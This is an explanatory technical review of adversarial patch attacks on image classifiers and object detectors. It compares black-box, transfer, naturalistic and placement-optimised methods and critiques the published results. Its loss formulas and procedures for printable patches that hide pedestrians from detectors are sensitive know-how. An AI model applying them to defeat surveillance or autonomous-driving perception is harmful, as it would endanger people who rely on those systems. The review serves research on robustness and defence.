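| AlexNet | yes | 56.2% | 11.3% | 25.6% |
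| Inception v3 | no | 69.6% | 41.2% | 10.6% |
| GoogLeNet | no | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% |
| MobileNet | no | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% |
| ResNet-50 trained on faint perturbations | no | 64.1% | 48.6% | 0.3% |

The patches mostly fail to make networks that weren't used in the optimisation predict the target class, but they still lower those networks' accuracy by 15 to 28 points. Some of that loss must come from covering part of the picture. Pintor and colleagues also tested random patches, and across models, accuracy on those images correlated almost perfectly with accuracy on clean images (0.99). With the optimised patches the correlation was 0.85, so these also exploit weaknesses that differ from model to model.

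A good result on this benchmark is weak evidence of safety, because it covers only ten patterns made for three other networks. Pintor and colleagues themselves call the evaluation approximate and recommend attacking the model directly for an accurate one.

### Queries instead of gradients

Without the weights, an attacker can still estimate the gradient by changing the patch slightly and measuring how the scores change. Doing this one pixel value at a time takes many queries. A colour patch of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so one complete gradient would take more than 3,000.

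Random search optimises a patch without estimating gradients. *Sparse-RS* (2020) introduced Patch-RS, which makes a random change to the patch's content or position, queries the model, and keeps the change only if the loss improves. Random search suits position better than gradient-based optimisation does, because position is measured in whole pixels.

*STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) tested Patch-RS on 500 ImageNet images, with a patch covering 2% of each image and a limit of 10,000 queries. The attack made ResNet-50 mislabel 93.6% of the images, using 1,408 queries on average. That average counts each failure as 10,000 queries, so the successful attacks needed about 820. When the attack aimed for a randomly chosen class, only 20% of attempts succeeded, and those needed about 4,400 queries. Targeted attacks are harder because they must raise one particular class's score above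 all the others, whereas an untargeted attack only has to lower the score of the correct class.

An attacker can also start by optimising the patch on a substitute model. In the black-box version of IAP, Dutta and Zhang first optimise the patch for 400 steps on a ResNet-50 of their own. They then refine it for 200 steps on the real target, estimating each gradient from the model's responses to random changes of the whole patch. With at most 12,000 queries per image, or 60 per step, the attack caused a wrong label on 89% to 97% of images across five target classifiers. Part of that success probably comes from transfer from the ResNet-50, which needs no queries to the target.

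*Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* describes a method for models that return only a label. The attacker copies a rectangle from a real picture of the target class onto the image under attack. Two opposite corners define the rectangle, so the attacker has to optimise only four whole numbers and no pixel values. An evolutionary algorithm mutates and recombines a population of candidate rectangles in search of the smallest one that still produces the target label.

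### Transformers and convolutional networks

Vision transformers appear almost immune to adversarial patches in transfer tests. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) ran ten classifiers on images carrying the patches from ImageNet-Patch. The target class appeared in 0.71% of cases for ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, and 0.67% for Swin-Tiny, compared with 7.04% for ResNet-50 and 11.74% for VGG-16. The accuracy of ViT-B/16 fell from 85.1% to 82.7%, while that of ResNet-50 fell from 82.7% to 60.9%. With random noise added to the patched images, the target class appeared more often for ViT-B/16 as well, in up to 5.7% of cases.

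But all these patches came from convolutional networks, so the test mainly shows that they don't carry over to a different design. (They don't carry over well to every convolutional network either. MobileNet-V2 reported the target class in only 4.49% of cases.)

Transformers lose most of their advantage when the attacker optimises the patch against them directly. In Dutta and Zhang's comparison, three of the five attacks succeeded at least 97.9% of the time on both Swin models. Those patches covered 14% of the image and may be too strong to reveal a difference between models, but Gupta and colleagues found little difference with smaller patches too. With a patch covering 2% of the image, Patch-RS fooled ViT-B/16 on 91.8% of images, ResNet-50 on 93.6% and VGG-16 on 94.4%. The test used 500 images, so gaps of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

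Gupta and colleagues also tested their own attack, which scatters thin coloured rectangles over the image. The targeted version, covering a nominal 2% of the area, succeeded on 70.8% of images with ViT-B/16, 43.0% with ResNet-50 and 80.0% with VGG-16. The transformer, ViT-B/16, falls between the two convolutional networks, so neither family was consistently more vulnerable in this test.

Some earlier work found transformers clearly weaker. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* reports that the transformer DeiT withstood natural corruption of small squares better than ResNet but was significantly more vulnerable to adversarial patches. *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023) attributes both results to attention. *Patch-Fool* (2022) attacks attention through a single token and concludes that transformers are not necessarily more robust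 than convolutional networks. An attack on one token controls an entire square of the transformer's grid. A sticker in a real scene would usually straddle several squares, so these results may overstate the danger from a small patch at an arbitrary position.

Differences in training complicate all these comparisons. *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) summarises a study by Bai and colleagues (2021), who trained DeiT-S and ResNet-50 with the same recipe. The two models became indistinguishable in robustness to adversarial attacks, including patches of texture.

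Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, kept the architecture nearly constant instead. They fine-tuned four versions of ViT-B/16, each with different pre-training, to tell people from other objects, and optimised a patch against each one. The patches made the models miss the person in 40%, 65%, 66% and 99.97% of images. The two supervised versions differed mainly in the size of the pre-training dataset, and the one with the larger dataset was harder to fool (40% against 66%). The patches covered 30% to 60% of the image, and Cools and colleagues report no random patch as a baseline, so part of each figure may come from covering the person. Covering alone is less likely to explain the spread from 40% to nearly 100%, since all four models faced patches in the same range of sizes.

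## How is a patch optimised to fool an object detector?

A patch optimised to fool a classifier does not necessarily fool a detector. In *DPATCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) pasted Brown and colleagues' toaster patch into photographs and ran the detector Faster R-CNN on them. The detector still found the objects in the scene and labelled them correctly.

A classifier's label comes from one average over the whole image, so a patch with extreme scores can determine the label by itself. Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, describe such a patch as a high-confidence toaster that overrides the other classes. A detector computes separate scores for each candidate box, mostly from the pixels near that box. A convincing toaster patch in one corner can therefore leave the scores for a bicycle on the other side almost unchanged. Liu and colleagues add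 that Faster R-CNN has roughly 20,000 candidate boxes, far more than a classifier patch can affect.

Their test is weak evidence for this explanation. They show only a few example images, and nobody had optimised the toaster patch against Faster R-CNN, so it could have failed simply because it did not transfer to that detector.

An attacker can fool a detector by lowering the scores of every box on one object or by disturbing the output for the whole image. Three attacks from 2018 and 2019 introduced losses for these purposes. Newer detectors have replaced the ones those attacks targeted, but attacks published in 2026 still use similar losses.

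### Drawing detections to the patch (2018)

The makers of a detector train it by comparing its boxes with a list of the correct ones. The loss counts errors in a box's position as well as in its class. Liu and colleagues kept this loss but replaced the list with a false one, on which the only object was the patch itself:

$$\min_P\; \mathbb{E}\,\big[L(x_{P,s};\, B_t, y_t)\big]$$

Here $x_{P,s}$ is the photograph $x$ with the patch $P$ at position $s$, $B_t$ is the outline of the patch, and $y_t$ is a class the attacker chooses. For example, the entry [0, 0, 40, 40, 15] means that the image contains one object, a person, filling the 40 by 40 pixels in the top left corner. The attacker changes the patch until the detector's output is close to this entry. For the untargeted version, the paper gives a formula that maximises the loss on the true objects, but the training procedure it describes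 uses the false list with the class set to 0.

The tests used Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 labelled classes. The untargeted patch lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 75.1% to 2.9%, and a 20 by 20 pixel patch with the target class "tv" lowered it to 1.0%. The published table gives a fall from 65.7% to 0% for the untargeted attack on YOLO, but its results for the 20 classes average 3.4%. The target class made a large difference. After 200,000 training iterations against Faster R-CNN, a "cow" patch lowered the mAP to 0.4% and a "boat" patch only to 33.5%.

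The patches also appeared to transfer extremely well. One made for YOLO lowered Faster R-CNN's score to 1.7%, below the 2.9% reached with the untargeted patch made for Faster R-CNN itself. Lee and Kolter found that Liu and colleagues never restricted the patch to valid pixel values. This flaw could explain the transfer, because values far outside the normal range might disrupt almost any network.

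### Suppressing the objects elsewhere in the image (2019)

Lee and Kolter dropped the false list. Their patch $\delta$ maximises the detector's ordinary training loss $J$ for the objects $y$ that are really in the image, including those the patch doesn't touch. Each step is

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta\, J(h(A(\delta,x,t)),\,y))\big)$$

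where $h$ is the detector and $t$ is a random transformation of the patch. The step moves every pixel value of the patch by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The clipping then moves any value below 0 or above 1 back to the nearest limit.

They also suggest why the false list works poorly. YOLO divides the image into a grid, and the patch's box belongs to a single cell, and that cell dominates the loss. Once the detector reports the patch, also reporting everything else adds little to the loss, and in practice the detector often did both. With the true list, every cell that overlaps a real object contributes to the loss, which rises most when the detector misses all the objects.

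They compared the two losses on the detector YOLOv3 with COCO photographs of 416 by 416 pixels.

| Patch | Pixel values | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.4% |
| Liu and colleagues' loss | unrestricted | 9.2% |
| Lee and Kolter | unrestricted | 0.25% |
| Liu and colleagues' loss | valid | 39.6% |
| Lee and Kolter | valid | 13.8% |

The valid patches did worse for other reasons besides clipping. The unrestricted patches were always 120 by 120 pixels and in the top left corner, whereas the valid ones were 80 to 120 pixels wide and varied randomly in position, angle and brightness. A randomly placed patch also sometimes covers an object. Lee and Kolter describe the valid patch made with the older loss as only marginally better than a random image, so most of its 16-point drop in mAP would probably have occurred without optimisation. Their own patch lowered the mAP by a further 26 points.

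The optimised pattern contained zebra stripes, and "zebra" had the lowest AP of any class, at 1.3%. False zebra boxes on the patch may partly explain the low AP. The patch also attracted most of the detector's candidate boxes, an effect Liu and colleagues had tried to achieve directly.

### Hiding the person who carries the patch (2019)

The attack by Thys and colleagues has the narrower aim of hiding whoever holds the patch. It targets YOLOv2, which reduces the image to a grid 32 times smaller in each direction and predicts five boxes per cell. A 416 × 416 pixel image therefore has 13 × 13 × 5 = 845 candidate boxes, each with an objectness score and a score for every class.

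The loss has three parts:

$$L = \alpha L_{nps} + \beta L_{tv} + L_{obj}$$

$L_{obj}$ is the highest objectness score in the image, so each optimisation step pushes down the score of the strongest box. When that score falls below another box's, the next step pushes down the new highest score. With enough steps, this can bring all the boxes on a person below the confidence threshold, as a hiding attack requires.

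The other two parts prepare the patch for printing:

$$L_{nps} = \sum_{p}\min_{c\in C}|p-c| \qquad L_{tv} = \sum_{p}\sqrt{v_p^2+h_p^2}$$

The first, the non-printability score, sums the distance from each pixel $p$ to the nearest colour in a set $C$ of printable colours. The second, the total variation, combines the differences $v_p$ and $h_p$ between each pixel and the next one vertically and horizontally, so minimising it favours smooth patterns over fine noise. The attackers chose the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by trial.

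Thys and colleagues optimised their patch without hand-labelled photographs. They ran the detector on clean pictures of people and placed the patch at the centre of each box the detector returned, varying the patch's angle, size, brightness and noise at random. They then ran the detector again to compute the loss. An attacker could do the same with footage from the target camera's location.

Thys and colleagues also tried minimising the score for the class "person", either alone or multiplied by the objectness score. Recall was 26.5% with objectness alone, 39.3% with the product and 77.6% with the class score alone, which was about ten points below recall with random noise. Minimising the class score tended to change the label instead of removing the box. One patch came to look like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. They argue that such a patch is less likely to transfer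 to a detector whose training data has no teddy bears.

### Patches for detectors that the attacker does not have

The patches by Thys and colleagues transferred poorly to other designs. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *T-SEA*, treated this as overfitting, the familiar problem of a model that learns its training examples too closely. In a patch attack, the detector is part of the training data, so the ideal remedy is to use many detectors. Finding several for the same task can be difficult, and optimising against all of them is slow, so they created variety from a single detector in three ways:

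- They cropped, rotated and recoloured the photographs slightly.
- They altered the detector at random. Many networks are built from blocks that add a correction $F(z)$ to their input $z$. A technique called ShakeDrop multiplies the correction by a random number between 0 and 2 about half the time, so each pass uses a slightly different network.
- They covered part of the patch with a grey square, 40% as wide as the patch, in 90% of cases. The pattern then can't depend on one small area.

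They also made the step size shrink more gradually and reduced the patch's width during training from 20% to 15% of the width of the person's box. The next table shows results for patches made on YOLOv2 and tested on photographs of pedestrians. As in the tests by Thys and colleagues, the score without a patch is 100% by definition.

| Patch | YOLOv2 | Average of seven other detectors |
|---|---|---|
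| Plain grey | 67.8% | 75.0% |
| Thys and colleagues | 5.7% | 36.5% |
| The same, with the new settings | 3.6% | 16.6% |
| Full T-SEA | 1.7% | 9.2% |

The two settings produced nearly three quarters of the improvement in transfer, before any of the three techniques were applied. The older patch probably transferred badly partly because its optimisation stopped too early.

Among the three techniques, covering part of the patch helped most. For patches made on YOLOv5, it lowered the average on unseen detectors from 48.3% to 32.5%, compared with 39.4% for ShakeDrop and 42.4% for the altered photographs. All three together reached 19.6%. (The starting point, supposedly the improved baseline, has exactly the figures given elsewhere for the original patch, so the combined gain may include the new settings.)

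The choice of source detector mattered more than the method. With full T-SEA, patches made on YOLOv3-tiny left the other detectors at 47.9% on average, a worse result than that of the ordinary patch made on YOLOv2.

In April 2026, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* returned to using several detectors. It describes one patch optimised against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together. The loss is a weighted sum of the two detectors' losses, and the weights change as the optimisation proceeds:

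$$\alpha_m \leftarrow \alpha_m - \eta\,\frac{\partial L_{total}}{\partial \alpha_m}$$

The derivative of a weighted sum of losses with respect to one weight is the loss which that weight multiplies, so the rule reduces the weight most for the detector the patch fools least. This is meant to stop one hard-to-fool detector from dominating, but it makes little difference in practice, since removing it raised mAP by only 0.1 to 0.4 points.

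The patch was trained on photographs of pedestrians, despite the driving theme, and then tested on COCO. The two older attacks in the table were optimised against YOLOv5 alone. SSD, another one-stage detector, is therefore the only one that none of the three patches was optimised against.

| Patch | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 58.9% | 47.0% | 56.9% |
| Thys and colleagues | 25.2% | 33.6% | 37.5% |
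| T-SEA | 28.2% | 34.4% | 40.1% |
| Two-detector patch | 23.6% | 29.3% | 32.1% |

The new patch lowered mAP by 5.4 points more than the next best patch on SSD, and by 2.5 points more on Pascal VOC. The gain from a second detector was modest. T-SEA did worse here than the 2019 attack it was designed to improve, on every detector and both datasets, which contradicts the results of Huang and colleagues.

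When an attacker combines detectors, the choice of detectors can matter more than whether the target is among them. A patch made on Faster R-CNN and SSD lowered YOLOv5's score to 28.2%, while one made on YOLOv5 and SSD lowered it only to 33.1%. This may be because patches made on Faster R-CNN transfer well. In tests by Huang and colleagues, ordinary patches made on it also transferred better than those made on any of the seven other detectors.

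Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) changed the loss instead in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, also published in April. They argue that if an attack lowers only the confidence scores, the detector's other stages can compensate. Their loss therefore combines three terms, plus a fourth that keeps the patch's colours moderate and smooth. The first term is the average confidence of the "person" boxes. The second is the overlap between those boxes and the real people, multiplied by confidence. The third grows with the overlap between pairs of high-scoring boxes and with the confidence of both boxes.

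Minimising the third term pushes boxes apart, so non-maximum suppression is less likely to delete them as duplicates, which is the opposite of the term's intended effect. The term may still help the attack because it also falls when the confidences fall. In tests on YOLOv5, removing any one of the three terms weakened the attack.

On pedestrian photographs, the patches lowered the mAP of the detector they were made for to 10.4%, averaged across eight detectors. Clean images again have an mAP of 100% by definition. When patches were tested on detectors they were not made for, mAP averaged 16.4% over all 56 pairs. The table's headings and the accompanying text are inconsistent about which detector in each pair was attacked, but the average is the same either way.

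Yan and colleagues report that their attack beats T-SEA on all eight detectors. However, their results for T-SEA are much weaker than those Huang and colleagues originally reported. They give 31.2% on Faster R-CNN and 8.8% on YOLOv5, while the original figures are 3.1% and 1.4%. By the original figures, T-SEA is the stronger attack on five of the six detectors that both papers tested. The papers use different image resolutions, so both sets of figures may be correct, but the claim that the newer attack beats T-SEA is hard to accept as it stands.

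### Attacking with scores alone

All the attacks so far need gradients from at least one detector. PatchBandit, which MohajerAnsari and colleagues published in June 2026, needs only the boxes, labels and scores that the target returns. It makes a separate patch for each image and chooses the position, pattern and size together:

1. It divides the image into a grid of possible positions and describes each by four features, such as how close it is to an object and how much the local texture varies. From earlier rounds it estimates how useful each feature is and how uncertain that estimate is. It then draws one random version of the estimate and picks the position that looks best under it, so that uncertain positions also get a chance.
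2. It tries several random variations of the pattern at that position and moves the pattern towards those that lowered the score of the image's top class.
3. If the best result hasn't improved for a set number of rounds, it enlarges the patch to the next size.

The attack stops when the top class's confidence has fallen by at least 0.25, to 0.10 or less, a result MohajerAnsari and colleagues call strict suppression.

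| Detector | Strict suppression | Median patch area |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 77.5% | 8.3% of the image |
| Faster R-CNN | 89.7% | 0.9% |
| YOLOS (a transformer) | 59.1% | 8.3% |

Letting the patch grow worked better than fixing its size. On YOLOv5, a patch fixed at 14.8% of the image succeeded 71.1% of the time, and one fixed at 3.7% succeeded 48.2%. Using features to choose the patch's position contributed little, as a version that didn't use them reached 78.9% on YOLOv5.

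These rates come from the attack's own protocol, which has no grey or random patch as a control. Some of the successes may have needed no adversarial pattern, because the attack can place the patch on the object, and a patch covering 8.3% of the image can hide a small object completely. For Faster R-CNN, the paper also reports a confidence drop of 0.075, which contradicts its figure of a drop of at least 0.25 on 89.7% of images, unless the column listing 0.075 measures something else.

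### Patches that look like ordinary pictures

Most optimised patches are garish and easy to notice. *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (Hu, Kung and colleagues, 2021) used the generator of a generative adversarial network (GAN) to produce patches that look like real pictures. The generator is a network that turns a list of numbers, called the latent vector, into a realistic image.

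In *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022), the attacker starts with a random latent vector, uses a GAN's generator to turn it into a picture, pastes the picture onto the training photographs and runs the detector. The loss comes from the box with the highest objectness and class probabilities. The attacker then follows the gradient back through the detector and the generator and changes the latent vector rather than the pixels directly, so the patch remains a picture that the generator can produce, such as one of a dog.

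The same restriction limits the attack, because the generator may be unable to draw the strongest patterns. *AdvART* (2023) calls this trade-off between naturalness and strength inevitable for GANs. It proposes optimising the pixels directly, with an extra loss term to keep the picture meaningful, and reports success rates of up to 91% in digital tests.

Other researchers replaced the GAN with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. *Diffusion to Confusion* (Lin, Chu and colleagues, 2023) did so because earlier methods needed a great deal of tuning to produce patches that were both inconspicuous and effective. *AdvLogo* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gave a diffusion model the prompt "a dog, 8k" and optimised the starting noise, along with one of the model's other inputs, to lower the detector's confidence. The prompt stayed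 fixed so that the patch would still look like a dog. *AdvLogo* adjusted the noise's frequency components because changing the noise values directly spoiled the picture.

They made patches of all three kinds on each of seven detectors. The table averages their results, with clean images at 100%.

| Patch | Detector it was made for | Six other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues (no limit on appearance) | 13.0% | 46.8% |
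| Hu and colleagues (GAN) | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Miao and colleagues (diffusion) | 34.5% | 47.9% |

By these figures, both kinds of naturalistic patch are much weaker against a known detector. Against unknown detectors, the diffusion patch is only about one point weaker, perhaps because having to look like a dog limits how far the pattern can overfit. An unoptimised dog picture left YOLOv2 at 67.5%, whereas the optimised one lowered it to 37.6%. The subject also matters, as a "tree" patch made on YOLOv2 left the other detectors at 54.0% on average, compared with 44.1% for the dog.

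How much a GAN weakens the attack is less certain than the table suggests. Miao and colleagues report 72.5% on YOLOv4 and 70.1% on YOLOv5 for the method of Hu and colleagues, but Yan and colleagues found it far stronger, at 22.6% and 19.8%. In their tests, the unrestricted patch was only 3 points better on YOLOv4 and 6 points better on YOLOv5. If the method needs as much tuning as Lin and colleagues say, some of the weak results may be due to competitors choosing poor settings.

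Generators also help attackers who can't access the detector's gradients. Lapid and colleagues made the universal patch in *Patch of Invisibility* (2023) by searching a GAN's latent space using only queries to the detector. A latent vector contains far fewer numbers than a patch has pixel values, so random variations are enough to estimate a useful search direction (*A Melting Pot of Evolution and Learning*, 2023).

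Evidence that people overlook these patches is limited. Hu and colleagues had people rate the pictures in several surveys, and their patches scored higher than earlier ones. Miao and colleagues used a model that predicts how attractive an image is. A picture of a dog may score well on both measures and still look odd on someone's coat, so neither measure shows that people would overlook the patch.

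## How much do the size and position of a patch matter?

Most attacks fix the patch's size in advance and place the patch in a corner, on the object or at random. These choices can matter more than the pattern. One pattern fooled ResNet-50 on 39% of images when placed at random, and on 84% when placed at the best position for each image.

### One pattern at every position

Those figures come from *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025), in which Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi studied position separately by leaving the pattern unchanged. They pasted each of the ten ImageNet-Patch patterns, at three sizes, into ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, moving the patch two pixels at a time. At each position, they recorded the label and confidence that ResNet-50 gave. They call the resulting dataset PatchMap.

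The plan comes to about 19 billion placements for all 50,000 images, but Kimhi and colleagues ran only about 110 million, or 0.6%. Excluding placements that extend beyond the image would cut the total by only about a fifth, so the maps may cover every position, but only for a small share of the images and patterns.

The table gives results for two patterns, named after their target classes. An image counts in the last column if the patch changed its label in at least one position.

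| Pattern | Side | Share of image | Random position | Best position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate | 50 pixels | 5.0% | 39% | 84% |
| Plate | 25 pixels | 1.2% | 19% | 79% |
| Plate | 10 pixels | 0.2% | – | 69% |
| Electric guitar | 50 pixels | 5.0% | 32% | 94% |
| Electric guitar | 25 pixels | 1.2% | 19% | 82% |
| Electric guitar | 10 pixels | 0.2% | – | 71% |

Choosing the best position instead of a random one multiplies success by two or three for the 50-pixel patches and by about four for the 25-pixel ones. The "plate" pattern does better than "electric guitar" at random positions but worse at the best ones.

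Some of these attacks might have succeeded without an adversarial pattern, because the best of the thousands of available positions may be one where the patch hides a bird's head. Kimhi and colleagues report no grey or noise patch as a control. The pattern's role is most doubtful for the 10-pixel patches, because shrinking the original pattern to that size merges about 25 pixels into one and destroys most of its detail.

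### Placing the patch on the object

An attacker who can't test thousands of positions needs a rule for choosing one. Kimhi and colleagues used a segmentation network, which estimates for each pixel whether it belongs to an object or to the background. If $b_{ij}$ is the estimated probability of background at pixel $(i,j)$, the rule puts the patch on the square $W$ with the highest total

$$\sum_{(i,j)\in W}(1-b_{ij})$$

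This takes one pass through an existing network and no queries to the classifier under attack. The next table compares the rule with random positions and with fixed offsets from the centre, using the 50-pixel "plate" pattern.

| Classifier | Random | Fixed | Guided by segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 39% | 32% | 46% |
| ResNet-18 | 57% | 46% | 63% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 48% | 41% | 55% |
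| EfficientNet-B1 | 37% | 35% | 43% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 36% | 31% | 39% |

Kimhi and colleagues report that, averaged over the four ordinary classifiers, the rule raises success by 8 percentage points over random placement and 13 over fixed placement. The table supports the 13-point figure, but the average gain over random placement is only 6.5 points. Their full table also covers two other patterns and a smaller size, and none of its gains over random placement exceeds 7 points. The comparison with fixed placement is less informative, because the fixed positions did worse than random ones in nearly every test.

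The rule also gives only a small part of the possible gain. On ResNet-50 it raises the success rate from 39% to 46%, while the best positions give 84%. For the 25-pixel patch it raises the rate from 19% to 21%, compared with 79% at the best positions. Kimhi and colleagues found that the most vulnerable positions are mostly on the object, but that much of the object is not especially vulnerable.

Other studies disagree on whether placement matters. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) reports a significant gain from optimised placement. *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (2020) found only a slight, statistically insignificant gain from putting patches in highly salient regions. Placing patches in the same kind of position for the attack as for the optimisation mattered more, and patches optimised at random positions lost little effectiveness wherever they were placed. The study's patches were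 meant to produce a specific wrong label, which an attacker is unlikely to get just by covering the object. PatchMap counts any wrong label as a success, and this difference may explain part of the disagreement.

### Models trained on attacked images

Adversarial training adds attacked images to a model's training data. Position also matters on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the table, though the gains are smaller, at 3 points over random placement and 8 over fixed placement. With the two other 50-pixel patterns, the gains on this model were 5 or 6 points over random placement and 12 or 13 over fixed placement, larger than the 4 and 9 points on the ordinary ResNet-50. The model's training method was designed for faint changes to the whole image, so it may do little about positions where patches work well.

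Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, trained small classifiers on images with patches. Their attack optimises the patch's position and pattern together. After each update to the patch's pixels, it tries moving the patch two pixels up, down, left and right, and makes the move that raises the loss most, if any does. The patch may not cover the central 10 by 10 pixels of the 32 by 32 image, so it can't hide the middle of the object.

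On German traffic signs, an ordinary classifier misread 12.5% of images with a patch near the top left corner. When the attacker could try many random positions, the classifier misread 95.4%, and optimising the position raised this to 98.8%. Training on patches in that one corner lowered the error there to 3.0%, but the error for optimised positions was still 93.9%. Training on patches at optimised positions lowered the error to 10.6% or less for every type of placement.

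Training on patches at optimised positions was less effective on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The best-trained classifier still failed on 45.1% of images when the attacker optimised the position. In the examples that Rao and colleagues mapped, patches could fool the ordinary classifier almost anywhere outside the centre, but could fool the classifiers trained with patches only at particular positions, if at all.

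### What it costs to find a position

The methods that need the least computation use a saliency or gradient map, which estimates how strongly each pixel affects the output. The attacker computes the map once and adds up its values under each possible patch position. Dutta and Zhang choose positions this way, with an extra term for visibility. *PBCAT* (2025), a training method for detectors, divides a randomly placed square into smaller ones and keeps the half of them with the largest gradients. Both methods need the weights of the target or a substitute model. The map can also be misleading, because a patch changes pixels by much more than the small amounts a gradient describes.

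Moving the patch during the optimisation takes more computation. Testing all four directions, as Rao and colleagues do, takes five forward passes per step instead of one, while testing one random direction takes two. Repeated random placement can be nearly as effective. A short attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on randomly placed patches caused errors on 16.8% of images with random positions and about 26% with optimised ones. With many more attempts, the error rates were 60.9% and 63.3%.

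Without gradients, the attacker has to search by querying the classifier. *Sparse-RS* compared random search with two other methods on 500 ImageNet images. Random search picks each new position from a square around the current one, and the square shrinks over time. One of the other methods uses reinforcement learning to train a program to choose positions and textures, rewarding choices that damage the classifier's output. The table shows results for ResNet-50, with at most 10,000 queries for an untargeted attack and 50,000 for a targeted one.

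| Search method | Untargeted, 20 by 20 pixels | Mean queries | Targeted, 40 by 40 pixels | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 79.5% | 2,808 | 55.6% | 30,290 |
| Reinforcement learning | 49.0% | 5,722 | 6.0% | 31,690 |
| Rao and colleagues' method, estimated gradients | 40.6% | 6,870 | 18.4% | 45,370 |
| Rao and colleagues' method, true gradients | 82.2% | – | 94.8% | – |

Random search did nearly as well as the white-box attack when any wrong label counted as success, but much worse when the attacker needed a particular label.

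Wei, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks*, made reinforcement learning much more efficient by not searching over pixels. Their program chooses the patch's position on a face and the settings for computing its pattern on substitute face recognition models. Averaged over six tests, the attack succeeded 65.6% of the time. Methods that changed only the pattern averaged 42% and 47%, and one that changed only the position averaged 39%. Two other methods that changed both averaged 55% and 62%, but they needed more than 1,000 queries in every test, compared with 11 to 77 for the new method.

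Learning probably contributes little to the lowest figure, 11 queries, because the program uses five queries per update and so can make only about two updates. Most of the success on that model probably comes from transfer and from trying several positions.

Wei and colleagues also moved finished patterns around the face and found that they worked mainly near the place they were made for. Similarly, the image-specific patches of Karmon and colleagues failed when moved by one pixel. An attacker therefore gains little by looking for a better position after optimising a pattern, unless the optimisation included many positions. In *Distributional Modeling for Location-Aware Adversarial Patches*, Wei, Ruan and colleagues (2023) optimise a distribution of good positions instead of a single one, partly because the best position is difficult to find through queries.

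An attacker with access to gradients can also optimise a patch's position as a continuous variable. An ordinary mask jumps from 0 to 1 at its edge, so it gives no useful gradient with respect to position. *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2021) replaces the jump with a gradual transition, which makes it possible to optimise a rectangle's position and shape along with its texture. The loss also penalises the rectangle's area.

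Zhu and colleagues also had to adapt the loss to detectors. If the loss counts only the most confident box, the patch's position becomes unstable because that box keeps changing during the search. If it counts all the boxes on the object equally, the inaccurate ones lead the search to worse positions. Their loss therefore weights each box by its overlap (IoU) with the object's true box.

### How success changes with size

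Larger patches generally work better, until nearly every attack succeeds. Random search fooled ResNet-50 on 79.5% of images with a patch covering 0.8% of the image, and Gupta and colleagues reached 93.6% with a patch covering 2%. The attack with the larger patch also needed half as many queries on average.

Larger patches also work better against detectors. When MohajerAnsari and colleagues increased a fixed patch from 3.7% to 14.8% of the image, the attack's success rate rose from 66.2% to 79.6% on Faster R-CNN and from 36.0% to 55.4% on YOLOS. The evidence is mixed on whether one-stage or two-stage detectors require larger patches. Zhu and colleagues needed smaller patches for one-stage detectors, but PatchBandit's median patch was about one-ninth as large on the two-stage Faster R-CNN as on the one-stage YOLOv5.

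Niederhut (2023), in *Area is all you need*, tested whether a small patch is weak because of its area or because the attacker optimised the pattern for a larger size. Niederhut optimised two patterns against YOLOv2, one at 30% of the size of a person's bounding box and the other at 20%, and printed each on T-shirts at two sizes. One person wore each shirt in about six seconds of video filmed from two metres away.

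| Size used in optimisation | Printed size | Frames in which YOLOv2 missed the person | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35 by 25 cm | 43% | 0.33 |
| 30% | 25 by 19 cm | 22% | 0.50 |
| 20% | 25 by 19 cm | 2% | 0.64 |
| 20% | 35 by 25 cm | 0% | 0.70 |
| Checkerboard (control) | – | 0% | 0.83 |

Niederhut concludes that a patch's total area matters more to its success than whether the pattern suits its printed size. Results for the first pattern support this: reducing its area by nearly half also cut its success by about half. Even when printed small, the pattern made for a small size had 2% success, compared with 22% for the other pattern.

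But area alone can't explain these results. The small print of the first pattern did much better than the large print of the second (22% against 0%), and the second pattern did slightly worse when larger. At equal area, the two patterns differed by 20 points when small and 43 when large, while enlarging the first pattern added 21 points. The choice of pattern therefore mattered at least as much as area. Niederhut suggests that useful gradients may be hard to find when training very small patches, so the second pattern may have been poor. With one participant and about 200 nearly identical frames per shirt, the experiment can't settle the question.

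Niederhut then optimised a small square to repeat over the whole shirt, and YOLOv2 missed the wearer in 89% of frames. This is better evidence that covering more of a person helps the attack, although the pattern also changed. The extra area did not make the attack transfer to other detectors, since YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN detected the wearer in every frame.

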